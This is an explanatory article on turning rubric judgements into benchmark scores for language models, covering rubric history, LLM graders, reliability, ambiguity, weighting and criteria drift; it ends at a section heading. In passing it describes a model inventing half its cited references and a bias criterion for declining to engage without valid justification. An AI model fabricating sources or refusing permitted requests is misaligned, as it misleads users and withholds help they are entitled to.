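# Turning rubric judgements into benchmark scores for language models

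## Rubrics, graders and benchmark scores

A rubric is a written scoring guide that lists what a piece of work should contain or avoid and describes what counts as better or worse. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays and science projects, and examination boards use them to keep hundreds of markers close to one standard. Since 2025 rubrics have also become a common way to score language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The scores go into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare models. A few lines of code can score a task with one right answer, such as a sum or a date. Tasks such as advising a patient or weighing up a merger have many good answers, so someone has to judge the response, and a rubric gives them a written standard to judge by.

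### Where rubrics come from

Examiners needed rubrics because they disagreed badly about essays without them. Diederich, French and Carlton measured this disagreement for the American testing organisation ETS in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961). They had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen, using nine possible grades and no guidance beyond the readers' own preferences. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. They gave 94% of the papers at least seven different grades, and every paper at least five. The median correlation between readers was .31, where 1 would mean that two readers' grades rise and fall together exactly and 0 that they are unrelated.

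More than half of the variation was random or due to personal quirks. The rest reflected five "schools of thought" among the readers, which differed in what they rewarded. *An assessment beach read* (Suskie, 2015), a short history of rubrics, lists the five as ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording. By 1974 Diederich had turned them into a rating slip with eight criteria, each on a five-point scale, with double weight for ideas and organisation. Two years of trials produced descriptions of high, middle and low work for each criterion. Suskie counts the slip as the start of the modern analytic rubric.

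The word "rubric" is much older. It comes from *ruber*, Latin for red, because monks opened each section of a manuscript with red letters. James Popham, an American specialist in educational testing, gives this origin in ASCD's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), along with the definition that many later writers use. He defines a rubric as having evaluative criteria, a description of each level of quality, and a scoring strategy, which may be holistic or analytic.

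In holistic scoring, the marker considers all the criteria together and gives the work one overall rating, perhaps 4 out of 6. In analytic scoring, the marker rates each criterion separately, such as 5 for ideas, 3 for organisation and 2 for mechanics. Holistic scoring is quick and leaves room for qualities that nobody thought to list, but a single rating doesn't show what went wrong. Analytic scoring shows where the work fell short, but somebody must decide how to combine the ratings, and a marker who likes an essay's ideas may also mark up its organisation, which examiners call the halo effect. Many benchmarks for language models use an extreme form of analytic scoring that breaks quality into small yes-or-no questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls these rubrics "atomic".

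Even a careful rubric can be interpreted in different ways. Advanced Placement, the American examinations that high-school students take for university credit, handles this by training its readers. They study the rubric alongside sample answers, practise with annotated feedback and then, according to ETS, mark a set of already scored answers to show that they apply the rubric consistently. A teacher who helped to prepare the 2009 literature examination described how the samples were chosen in the Washington Examiner's *An inside look at Advanced Placement test grading* (2009). The guidelines, with a scale from 1 to 9, stayed the same from year to year, but ten teachers met early to pick essays that illustrated each score before 1,000 readers started on nearly a million essays. In practice, the standard therefore consisted of the written rubric, the samples and the check on readers, and much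 of the work on automated graders amounts to recreating the last two for a machine.

### Why a program cannot just compare texts

The simplest way to score an answer is exact match, which checks whether the answer is identical to the key. This works for an answer like "1789" but not for a paragraph of advice. Word-overlap measures give credit for partial matches. BLEU, developed for machine translation, computes the share of an answer's words and short phrases that also occur in a reference answer written in advance. ROUGE, developed for summarisation, usually computes the share of the reference that also occurs in the answer.

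Scoring answers by word overlap can rank a dangerous answer far above a good one. Suppose a user asks what to do about their father's chest pain, and the reference answer is "Call an ambulance and do not let him drive." The answer "Do not call an ambulance and let him drive" uses the same nine words, and six of its eight two-word phrases match the reference. The answer "Phone emergency services now; he must stay out of the driver's seat" gives the right advice but shares no words with the reference.

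Word overlap is also a poor measure of quality for real answers. *RECOM* (2026) compared five small open models on 11,528 questions from Reddit. Their single-word BLEU scores all lay between 21.1% and 22.6%, while answers randomly paired with the wrong questions still scored 15.6% to 17.6%. The scores separated relevant answers from irrelevant ones but barely separated the models, whose order changed with the variant of the measure. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), experts marked answers to business questions for European executives. On the questions that had a reference answer, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 had identical BLEU and ROUGE scores, although the experts put them almost half a point apart on a five-point scale. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, reports correlations of only .13 to .21 between ROUGE and experts' scores for legal summaries. It adds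 that overlap measures penalise a defensible solution for using different words and reward copying the reference.

In exceptional cases, overlap measures correlate well with human judgements. *CUS-QA* (2025) found correlations above .85 with human judgements of whole systems on text questions, probably because so many of the answers were names. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, found correlations of about .7 with the grades of human reviewers, who were also marking against the reference solution. Overlap works well when a single reference text contains most of what matters. This is less and less true for long answers from current models. According to *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), that is a large part of why researchers turned to language models as graders.

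### What an automated grader does

An automated grader is a language model, together with its prompt and settings, that applies a rubric to answers. The prompt and settings count as part of the grader because changing either can change the decisions. The research literature mostly calls the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". A program puts the task, the answer and one or more criteria into a prompt, sometimes with a reference answer, and asks for a decision in a fixed format, such as "met" or "not met" with a one-line reason. It records the reply, then moves to the next criterion or answer.

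From the 1960s on, programs such as Project Essay Grade predicted human marks from surface features like word counts. A language model can respond to what an answer means, which makes it possible to check criteria one at a time. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), another survey, distinguishes the rubric, which is the standard, from the grader, which is whoever or whatever applies it. People can apply a rubric written for a machine. A model can also grade without a rubric if someone asks it for a mark out of ten, but then nobody can inspect the standard behind the mark.

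The combination spread quickly in 2025 and 2026. By mid-2026, the survey by Chen, Han and colleagues listed rubric-scored benchmarks in medicine (HealthBench, with 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians), finance, law, research reports and slide presentations. *FinProBench* (2026) tests office work in finance, with one task for each of 20 professional roles. A panel of four models checks each piece of work against 38 to 49 yes-or-no criteria.

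### From criterion to benchmark score

Four things stand between a rubric and the number in a results table:

criterion → verdict → response score → benchmark score

A criterion is one separately judged requirement in the rubric. For the question about chest pain, a hypothetical rubric has four criteria: the answer tells the user to call an ambulance at once, tells him not to let his father drive, mentions aspirin only with a warning about allergies, and does not guess at a diagnosis. A verdict is the grader's decision on one criterion for one answer. The response score combines all the verdicts on that answer. If the answer meets every criterion except the third, and all four count equally, its response score is 3/4, or 0.75. The benchmark score is the number reported for the model, usually the mean of its response scores over all tasks.

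Errors can occur at every step, starting with the criteria. The rubric may omit something that matters, include something that doesn't, or be worded ambiguously. No grader, however good, can correct these faults, because a faithful grader applies the criteria as written.

A grader can give a wrong verdict even when the criterion is sound. It may overlook a sentence, mistake a confident tone for a correct claim, or give a different verdict when the same prompt is run again. How often this happens varies widely. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) cites a review of studies in which agreement between model graders and human markers ranged from 0.45 to 0.99, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

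Combining verdicts into a response score requires a judgement about what matters. With equal weights, an answer that leaves out the ambulance but gets everything else right also scores 0.75. Nagl describes a similar problem in a Polish study, where a model graded three model-written legal judgments for a professional examination. The model had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examining committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points. Separate deductions for such errors might have helped, though nobody has tested that on this case.

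The benchmark score is affected by all of this, and also by which tasks the benchmark happens to include. Averaging over 500 tasks mostly cancels random errors, such as when a grader is too harsh on one answer and too lenient on the next. But if the grader is too lenient on every long answer, a model that writes at length keeps its unearned advantage no matter how many tasks there are. A grader can also rank the models correctly but misjudge the gaps between them. In *EuroExec*, an automated grader ranked six models by rubric score in the same order as the experts did, but it put 1.82 points between the best and the worst, where the experts had put 1.10.

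### What a benchmark needs that a teacher does not

Popham wrote for teachers, and his advice is close to the opposite of what a benchmark needs. He wanted rubrics with three to five criteria, a page or two long and general enough to teach from. He complained about test publishers who tied their criteria to a single task, though he admitted that such criteria make scoring faster and agreement between scorers more likely. He told teachers to choose teaching value over agreement if they couldn't have both. A benchmark isn't used for teaching, so it can use a long list of task-specific criteria to make agreement more likely.

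A benchmark also needs to hold every answer to the same standard. According to Nagl, German examination law lets each examiner set their own standard for a task, provided they apply it to every script, and treats a point scheme as an aid from which the examiner may depart. That is reasonable for an expert who must answer for a grade, but on a benchmark it would make a model's score depend on who marked it. However, *FinAutoRubric* (2026) points out that financial institutions differ in what they count as good work, so a public benchmark with one fixed standard cannot test a model against a particular firm's standard.

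A benchmark score needs a defined scale because readers see it without the context that a class and a conversation give a teacher's grade. Arnal and colleagues count a task as solved if the answer averages at least 3 out of 5 on the general rubric and fulfils at least 60% of a checklist written for that task. These thresholds are debatable, but they let readers understand what it means that the best model solved 56.9% of the tasks.

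Their study also shows why human marking is expensive and hard to repeat. An expert took about five hours to read six long answers to one question, or some 50 minutes per answer. Two experts read every answer, and the whole exercise took more than 4,000 hours. Scoring a new model would require the same experts again, or new ones whose scores would differ. An automated grader can mark the new model's answers the same day for far less money, but it does not supply a margin of error. A table that puts one model at 62 and another at 60 is of little use until readers know whether a second run, or another 500 questions, would reverse their order.

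### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel gradings of the same answers agree. Validity is how well a score measures the quality it is said to measure. People who report on automated graders often show that the scores are reliable and let readers assume they are valid.

Suppose a medical benchmark is meant to measure whether a model's advice has evidence behind it, and one criterion reads "The answer cites a source for its advice." Three graders check the same 20 answers. Every answer ends with a journal reference, so all three graders mark the criterion as met every time, and they do so again a week later. The graders agree perfectly, but the model made up half of the references. The score only measures whether an answer contains a citation, and adding a fourth grader would only increase the agreement. The criterion has to change to require that the source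 exists and supports the advice.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined a system in which several language models work as a team. The original study was meant to count falsehoods that a model asserted. However, the question in the grader's prompt covered any statement that conflicted with the facts, so a model that reported a teammate's mistake was counted as hallucinating. When the researchers scored the labels of three capable graders in the original way, they got the same false result. The mismatch affected one side of the comparison more than the other, so it biased the result rather than just adding noise.

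Long before language models, essay examiners had tests that were easy to score consistently but did not measure the quality of the ideas. According to Suskie, Diederich's team found that the writing tests of their day correlated with only two of the five things readers cared about, mechanics and wording.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for language models in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They edited scientific claims in two ways. Some edits changed only the style, so the verdict on whether the claim went beyond its evidence should have stayed the same. Others changed the substance, for instance by deleting a "may" or extending a finding from one river basin to all of them, and human annotators confirmed that the verdict should change. The researchers tested seven graders in four subject areas, with the cut-off between verdicts set so that all seven were about equally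 steady. The graders kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the substantive ones. A grader that always gave the same verdict would pass the steadiness test perfectly.

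## What makes a rubric hard to apply automatically

People fill the gaps in a rubric without noticing that they do so. Suppose a support team uses this one to judge advice for users who have lost an account to a hacker:

> The answer is accurate and covers the important steps. It contains nothing harmful, suits the user's situation and does not overwhelm them. Mistakes about safety matter most.

An experienced colleague could grade with the rubric by using their own judgement where it is incomplete. An automated grader would also return a score for every answer, but nobody reading the scores could tell which parts came from the rubric and which from the model's own habits. The first step is therefore to go through the rubric and mark everything that works only because a person supplies judgement.

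### Marking up the rubric

Two people who know the subject can do this with a dozen real answers, most of them neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

1. Each person underlines every word that a stranger could apply in more than one way. In the example these are "important", "harmful", "suits", "overwhelm" and "most". "Accurate" can stay if both agree where to look up the facts.
2. They grade the answers separately. Beside each verdict they note anything they relied on that the rubric does not contain, such as a guess about the user or a comparison with an earlier answer.
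3. They also write down every verdict they would accept from a sensible colleague, as well as the one they chose.
4. They compare notes and label each gap with its cause: a word with several meanings, a word with a blurred border, a private weighting, missing context, two criteria that pull against each other, or a standard that moved during the grading.

Two raters with the same training may miss the same faults, so a checklist is useful afterwards. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine ways rubrics fail, including subjective language, criteria that bundle several requirements, missing or duplicate criteria, and weights that do not match the criteria's importance. A model cannot yet mark up rubrics alone. The researchers damaged sound rubrics in known ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault, if there was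 one. It was right 56.7% of the time, and it recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

### Several meanings and blurred borders

A word such as "harmful" is both ambiguous and vague, two problems that *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes. An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings. Harm, for example, may be physical, emotional or reputational. A term is vague when it has one meaning but no clear point at which it stops applying, as with "tall", since no particular height makes a person tall.

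Defining a rubric's terms removes ambiguity. Suppose an answer tells the hacked user to warn all their contacts. A rater who counts reputational harm might mark the answer down because the warning could embarrass the user, while a rater who thinks of money and data would approve of it. Defining harm as loss of money, data or physical safety settles the disagreement.

The same definition does not settle whether it is harmful to suggest waiting an hour for the support desk before locking a bank card. Waiting adds some risk of loss, and the rubric still does not state how much risk makes advice harmful. The team could give the grader a rule that any delay over 30 minutes is harmful, but the grader would then accept a 29-minute delay and reject a 31-minute one. The cutoff would also be a policy decision by the team, since the word "harmful" does not imply it. A benchmark may well need such cutoffs,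 but whoever sets them should publish them and say that they are choices.

Either problem can lead to what *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls rating indeterminacy, where more than one rating of the same answer is reasonable under the rubric. It differs from ordinary disagreement because a single rater may find both "met" and "not met" defensible. Guerdan and colleagues trace it to missing linguistic or cultural context, which they call ambiguity, and to incomplete definitions, which they call vagueness. Their "vagueness" includes gaps that a better definition would close, so the two papers use their terms differently.

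In *HelpBench*, Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder the subjective criteria are for a grader to apply. Their benchmark has 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, adapted from Reddit posts. Experts with more than ten years in the field wrote factual criteria for each question. For example, one user asks how a Tor bridge, an unlisted entry point to an anonymity network, can hide Tor use if governments can find bridges too. An answer earns five points for explaining that certain software disguises the traffic, and three for confirming that governments can obtain and block bridges. Every rubric also contains the same delivery criteria, such as tone, simplicity and relevance.

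Meiklejohn and colleagues scored one model's answer to each question and compared their scores with those of an automated grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation was 0.96 on the factual criteria, 0.78 on delivery and 0.85 overall. Wording alone does not explain the gap, because the researchers had already asked the grader to explain its verdicts, looked for places where it read a delivery criterion differently from them, and rewritten the descriptions until the correlation stopped improving. They attribute the remaining gap to the subjectivity of the criteria, and say they may have applied the criteria inconsistently themselves. Some of the gap may also arise because the answers were similar in delivery, since a correlation falls when answers hardly differ. Because these specialists tuned the wording using the same correlation, 0.78 may overstate how well the grader agrees with them.

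### One number for a contested term

Political bias is harder to grade than tone because people disagree about what it is. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. The automated grader, GPT-5 thinking, checks an answer for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and declining to engage without a valid justification. It lists the problems of each kind, scores each kind, and returns a final score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

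Selective coverage counts as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that political traditions disagree about which viewpoints are legitimate, and about what "objectivity" and "valid justification" mean. The grader therefore has to choose one interpretation, and the score doesn't show which one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this ambiguity collapse.

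Suppose a user asks one of OpenAI's neutral questions, about the role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The answer sets out several positions but omits the case for closing the border completely. If a viewpoint is legitimate whenever millions of voters hold it, the answer is one-sided and might deserve 0.4. If a viewpoint must also be workable under existing law, the omission may not be a fault, and the answer deserves 0. To return one number, the grader must choose a definition of legitimacy, decide whether the omission is large enough to count, weigh it against the other four kinds of bias, and put the result on a scale with no natural unit. It might return 0.4 or 0, or it might return 0.2, which is wrong under both definitions.

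OpenAI refined its definitions over several rounds and checked the grader against reference answers it had written to illustrate objectivity. It also tied "valid justification" to its Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, which narrows that term considerably. The published description does not tie "legitimate" to any similar standard. Readers might also misinterpret the bottom of the scale, since even the reference answers do not score zero. OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, which is informative as a comparison under one grader's interpretation of the rubric. Its estimate that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias is a claim about how often bias actually occurs, so it depends much more heavily on that interpretation being right.

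### Weights that raters keep in their heads

The instruction "Mistakes about safety matter most" puts safety first but leaves the rater to decide nearly everything else about the weights, such as how many polite sentences make up for one unsafe step. Experts have answers to such questions in mind, but they don't all have the same ones.

Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) built *DOGBENCH*, a benchmark of software documentation. An AI agent receives a change to an open-source program, or a report of a gap in its documentation, and must update the documentation or correctly leave it alone. Each criterion has a priority from P0, for a defect that would by itself send the work back, down to P3. When maintainers of the projects reviewed the work, they ranked the criteria below P0 differently. Some cared much more about style than others did, and some wanted comprehensive coverage while others wanted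 a simple path that readers could follow. Liu and colleagues called each maintainer's preference "a defensible choice" and concluded that no single weighting of the lower priorities would fit them all.

They therefore gave all criteria equal weight and handled critical failures separately, by capping the score. They also published the priority labels so that anyone can apply other weights. Equal weighting is still a choice, though, and perhaps one that no maintainer would have made. It also makes the score depend on how finely the rubric is divided. Some criteria overlap, so an answer can lose several points for a single fault, but when the team tried to merge overlapping criteria, they sometimes lost distinctions that mattered.

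Maintainers also left out whole requirements. When models generated a second set of rubrics for the same tasks, 137 of the models' criteria had no counterpart in the maintainers' rubrics. Of these, 76 were routine or defensive checks, such as following the project's conventions or not inventing content. A maintainer would hardly think to write down that a command in the manual must exist, so an automated grader that works strictly from the maintainer's list would accept an invented command.

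Written weights can be wrong as well. Aich and colleagues examined 48 rubrics written by human experts and found that 10 put more of the score on less essential criteria. GPT-5.5 judged which criteria were essential, acting as a panel of five expert personas, so the finding shows that the experts' weights conflict with a model's judgement. That is a good reason to review the ten rubrics, but weak grounds for changing them automatically.

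Two graders given the same rubric can weight its parts differently. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that sends a model paired requests from opposing political sides and asks whether it treats them even-handedly. Two automated graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, agreed on 92% of the pairs. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the gap between their results was largest for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer was pleasant and neutral but never did what the user had asked, or one side received a clearly more persuasive case. Anthropic suggests that the graders may have weighted parts of the rubric differently, though they also expressed confidence in different ways, so it could not match their thresholds exactly. A model that tends to write bland non-answers would score better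 under GPT-5 than under Claude.

### Context and trade-offs

Whether advice "suits the user's situation" depends on facts outside the rubric, and sometimes outside the answer. A user who has already run a virus scan does not need advice to run one. A brisk tone is fine for a forgotten password but may be wrong for someone whose former partner is tracking their phone. A rubric can state such conditions, but only those its writers foresee. Liu and colleagues do this with conditional criteria, which count towards the score only when the submitted text meets their condition.

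Sometimes the grader lacks the evidence that people used. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, asked 16 language models to rate primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. Human experts had rated the same lessons from video, but the models had only transcripts. A transcript can show that a teacher waited after a question, but it is unlikely to show that half the class had stopped listening, and rewording the criterion cannot supply that missing evidence.

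Other criteria are clear individually but conflict with each other. Covering every important step makes an answer longer, and a long answer may overwhelm a frightened user. A person reading the whole answer balances the two, but a grader that checks each criterion separately does not. Suppose the support team turns its rubric into ten criteria for useful steps and one for brevity, all with equal weight. An exhaustive answer meets the ten criteria for steps but fails the one for brevity, so its response score is 10/11, or 0.91. A short answer with only the six steps the user needs tonight, in a form they can follow, scores 7/11, or 0.64. All 22 verdicts are correct, so if the team thinks the second answer is better, the fault lies in the rubric.

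### Standards that move during grading

Raters also change their minds about the rubric as they read. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) made this widely known among builders of language-model systems. In the study, nine practitioners used a tool that suggested criteria, collected their thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades, and then picked automated checks that matched those grades. The task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets.

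Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, even though the tool would have made them start a new round. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model failed, they wanted to require only that most were. One participant admitted giving bad grades to outputs he or she did not think were bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift and wrote that people need to grade outputs to find out what criteria to grade them by.

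People can mean different things by the same short criterion. In their hashtag example, all nine participants wanted no entities with hashtags in the output, but one meant that "#Nike" in a tweet should produce no entity at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same automated check, which looked for the "#" character and matched only the second participant's grades. More grading would not have fixed this, since the first participant had not yet put the requirement into words.

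The study was small and used GPT-4 on a single task, and one short session per person is not enough to establish its suggestion that criteria may never settle. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that participants again adapted and expanded their criteria in response to outputs, but questioned whether they were discovering what they cared about or fitting their criteria to the peculiarities of the outputs they saw.

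For a benchmark, it matters how raters change a rubric after seeing a model's outputs. A rater who notices an invented phone number and adds a criterion against invented contact details improves the rubric, because the new criterion applies to any model. But a rater who relaxes "all" to "most" because the current model keeps failing lowers the standard to fit that model, and the score then depends on which model the rater happened to see.

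Recent benchmarks try to limit drift in the criteria by looking at outputs before they fix the rubric. *HelpBench* had experts write each set of factual criteria with two sample answers at hand, drawn from six models. In *DOGBENCH*, a model compares anonymous candidate texts side by side and looks for differences that the draft rubric misses. A difference becomes a criterion only if separate evidence shows that readers need it. This does not stop drift entirely. Liu and colleagues later revised three criteria for one task because the originals had mixed up separate requirements. When criteria change in this way, the team can grade every answer again under the final version.

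### Noise or information

One view of the disagreement that remains is that it is noise, which better wording removes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute this view to He and colleagues, who had a panel of models apply the written principles that Anthropic uses in training. The models often reached different verdicts on the same case, and He and colleagues proposed refining the rules until the disagreement went away. The hashtag dispute supports this view, since one more sentence in the criterion would have ended it. So does the 0.96 on *HelpBench*'s factual criteria. In Anthropic's test of political bias, human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time, less often than the models did, which looks like carelessness that a machine can avoid.

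Agreement between models is weaker evidence of a clear criterion than it looks, though, because graders with a common bias will also agree about an unclear one. Hardy and Kim found that the models' ratings of lessons correlated more with one another than with those of the experts, whose training included certification and continual recalibration. The models' ratings of separate aspects of teaching, such as language support and remedial help, also rose and fell together more than the experts' did. The models seem to have applied a shared, general notion of good teaching to every aspect, much like an examiner under the halo effect.

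Gur-Arieh and colleagues take the opposite view of He's results. The panel of models disagreed in 85% of scenarios on the principle about humanity's benefit, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues read as a sign that several moral positions are reasonable. They argue that unanimous agreement would have been worse, because it would have made a choice between values look like a fact.

Guerdan and colleagues show exactly what a single verdict destroys. Suppose raters must answer yes or no to whether a comment is toxic. Let *y* be the share who find only "yes" reasonable and *b* the share who find both answers reasonable, and let *p* be the chance that someone in the second group says "yes" when forced to choose. Then

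share answering "yes" = *y* + *p* × *b*

If half the raters answer "yes", they may be split into two camps that contradict each other (*y* = 0.5, *b* = 0), or every rater may find both answers acceptable and pick one at random (*y* = 0, *b* = 1, *p* = 0.5). The recorded votes are the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the raters' views from forced choices unless the instructions cover every combination of acceptable answers, for instance with a "maybe" option for cases where both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Among other effects, losing this information can lead to choosing a worse grader. The published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports picks up to 31% worse than those made with the fuller ratings.

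Making a grader pick one label for an ambiguous comment also takes a decision away from whoever uses the scores. A moderator for a children's site may want to treat every possibly toxic comment as toxic, while a news archive may want to treat them as non-toxic. Both can do so only if the data mark such comments as ambiguous.

When a criterion concerns checkable facts, disagreement between raters is mostly noise, and a team that welcomes it is neglecting its rubric. When a criterion depends on a word like "legitimate", rewording it can also produce agreement, but it does so by picking a side. For any disputed criterion, it is useful to ask whether a new definition would correct a misunderstanding or overrule what some raters believe.

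### Deciding what to automate

A small trial can answer that question for each criterion. After a first attempt to word the criterion more clearly, three informed people apply it separately to about 30 answers, and each lists every verdict they would accept. They then discuss the answers they disagreed on.

| What happens in the trial | What to do with the criterion |
|---|---|
| All three accept only one verdict, the same one, on nearly every answer | Automate it |
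| They differ, but a clearer definition ends the dispute | Reword it and repeat the trial with new answers |
| They agree on clear cases and accept both verdicts near the border | Automate the clear cases and send the borderline ones to people |
| They agree, but only by using evidence that the grader lacks | Supply the evidence, or leave the criterion to people |
| They hold to different verdicts for reasons they can defend, and new definitions only move the dispute | Report it in words, or give a separate score for each named reading |

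"Nearly every" should be defined as a number before the trial starts, such as 27 answers out of 30. This is a rough screen, since that result is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 97%. Passing it shows only that people can apply the criterion consistently, not that the grader will match them.

An automated system needs a way to refer borderline cases to people. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the case goes to the people who write the policy, who may also find that the text needs repair. This catches only the cases where the model's verdict changes with the wording. If the model consistently applies one contested reading, its verdicts won't conflict, so the trial with people has to come first.

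In the support team's rubric, "tells the user to change the password from a device the hacker has not touched" should be easy to grade automatically. For "does not overwhelm them", the grader can probably judge the clear cases and leave the borderline ones to a person. The grader can judge "suits the user's situation" only if the prompt includes what the user has already tried, and "matters most" is a weight that the team must set itself. If the team also judged political answers, it could replace a score for covering "legitimate viewpoints" with a statement such as "the answer leaves out the case for closing the border", and let readers decide whether that was a fault.

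## Rewriting the rubric as criteria a grader can check

Once a team has decided which parts of its rubric to automate, it has to write them as separate criteria. A requirement such as "explains the risks clearly" usually becomes several criteria. Each rewrite makes the requirement easier to check but slightly changes its meaning, and the changes add up.

### From one requirement to several criteria

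Suppose a user who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The rubric requires an answer that "explains the risks clearly". A team might rewrite this requirement in four steps.

| Step | New criteria | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|
| Split the sentence | The answer names the main risks; it explains them; it is easy to follow | How the parts work together. An answer can do all three and still leave the user unsure whether to take the drug |
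| Name the risks | The answer warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure; that it can damage the kidneys; that it can cause stomach bleeding | Credit for a real risk missing from the list, such as an asthma attack |
| Replace "explains" with something visible | The answer tells the user which symptoms mean they should stop and get help | Other good explanations, such as why the drug works against the tablets |
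| Replace "easy to follow" with something visible | The answer puts every medical term into plain words; it gives the first warning within three sentences | Clarity itself. A muddled answer can do both, and a clear one may start with something else |

A grader can now check each of the team's six criteria against particular sentences in the answer. Naming the risks is usually worth the drawbacks, because it gives the grader knowledge it may lack. As Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, a grader can't check that an answer has all the relevant clinical facts without having them all itself. A criterion that requires the paracetamol dose for a 50-kilogram user gives the grader a specific fact to look for.

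Dhole and Agichtein (2026) tested whether specific criteria help graders in *RubricRAG*. They gave graders pairs of answers to questions from HealthBench, the medical benchmark. In each pair, a physician had written one answer, and a model had written the other to satisfy criteria for unrelated questions. The graders picked the physician's answer more often with criteria written for that question than with 37 shared criteria or five general qualities such as accuracy. Both answers often met the general criteria, which produced ties. But the physician's answers were not reliably better, which weakens the test. When Skalnes and colleagues repeated the comparison, those answers scored higher on HealthBench's own expert rubrics only about 60% of the time.

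Replacing "easy to follow" is the riskiest of the four steps, because plain words and an early warning are only signs of clarity. The team can measure how much the replacement misses by also asking people to judge a few dozen answers against the original sentence. If people find that many answers meeting all six criteria are unclear, the team should change the criteria or leave clarity to human graders.

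### Three types of criterion

All six criteria call for a yes or a no, but other types of criteria are possible. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) distinguish three types in *Autorubric*, their paper on an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics.

- A yes-or-no criterion suits a requirement with a threshold that the team can defend. The answer either warns of stomach bleeding or it doesn't. The drawback is that a passing mention counts as much as a careful warning.
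- Ordered levels suit a quality that comes in degrees. Each level needs a description of what the grader would see, such as 0 for no risks, 1 for risks without advice and 2 for risks with advice on what to do. Without a description, one grader's 3 out of 5 may be another's 4, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that models sometimes give nearly every answer the same number.
- Unordered categories suit answers that differ in kind. The grader might record whether the answer recommends taking ibuprofen, avoiding it or asking a pharmacist first, or makes no recommendation. The team then decides what each category is worth, and two categories can have the same value.

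Rao and Callison-Burch tried all three types on CHARM-100, a set of 100 short chatbot conversations. A language model wrote the conversations and the reference labels, with deliberate conflicts between criteria, such as an answer that sounds natural but is factually wrong. Gemini 3 Flash then graded the conversations. On the single yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy, it matched the reference label 87% of the time. On the four criteria with ordered levels (satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity), it chose the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time but came within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Its errors tended towards the ends of the scale. On the one criterion with unordered categories, response length, it was right 81% of the time, but it identified 70% of the answers that were too brief and only 14% of those that were too long.

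Rao and Callison-Burch warn that these figures are not a general ranking of the three types. With only one yes-or-no criterion and one set of categories, nobody can separate the effect of the type from the effect of the subject. Factual accuracy might be just as easy to grade on four levels. An ordered scale also gives a grader more ways to be wrong. On kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, naturalness was highest of the six criteria at 0.72, and factual accuracy was 0.64. Those two values are not comparable either, because the version of kappa for ordered levels gives partial credit for near misses. The labels are also uncertain, because a second round of annotation on 50 conversations agreed with them at a kappa of only 0.69.

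*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that search for sources and write reports, compared a three-level scale with yes-or-no verdicts. Agreement between graders and people, where 1 is perfect, was 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels and 0.72 to 0.76 with yes-or-no verdicts. The researchers concluded that partial credit only added ambiguity, but some of the gain may be arithmetic. If a person chooses "partly met" and the grader chooses "fully met", counting both as "met" removes the disagreement without improving either judgement.

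*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more levels made the grader's scores modestly more consistent. Moving from three levels to five raised reliability to at least 0.90 on three criteria for conversation, but seven levels brought no consistent further gain. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a grading model called Jev was too generous on yes-or-no criteria and, on most of the test sets, too strict on ordered ones. But every grader was too generous on some criteria and too strict on others, even when grading the same answers, so the type of criterion may not have been the cause. It is sensible to choose the type that fits the quality being graded and then measure agreement for each criterion separately.

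### Common faults and how to find them

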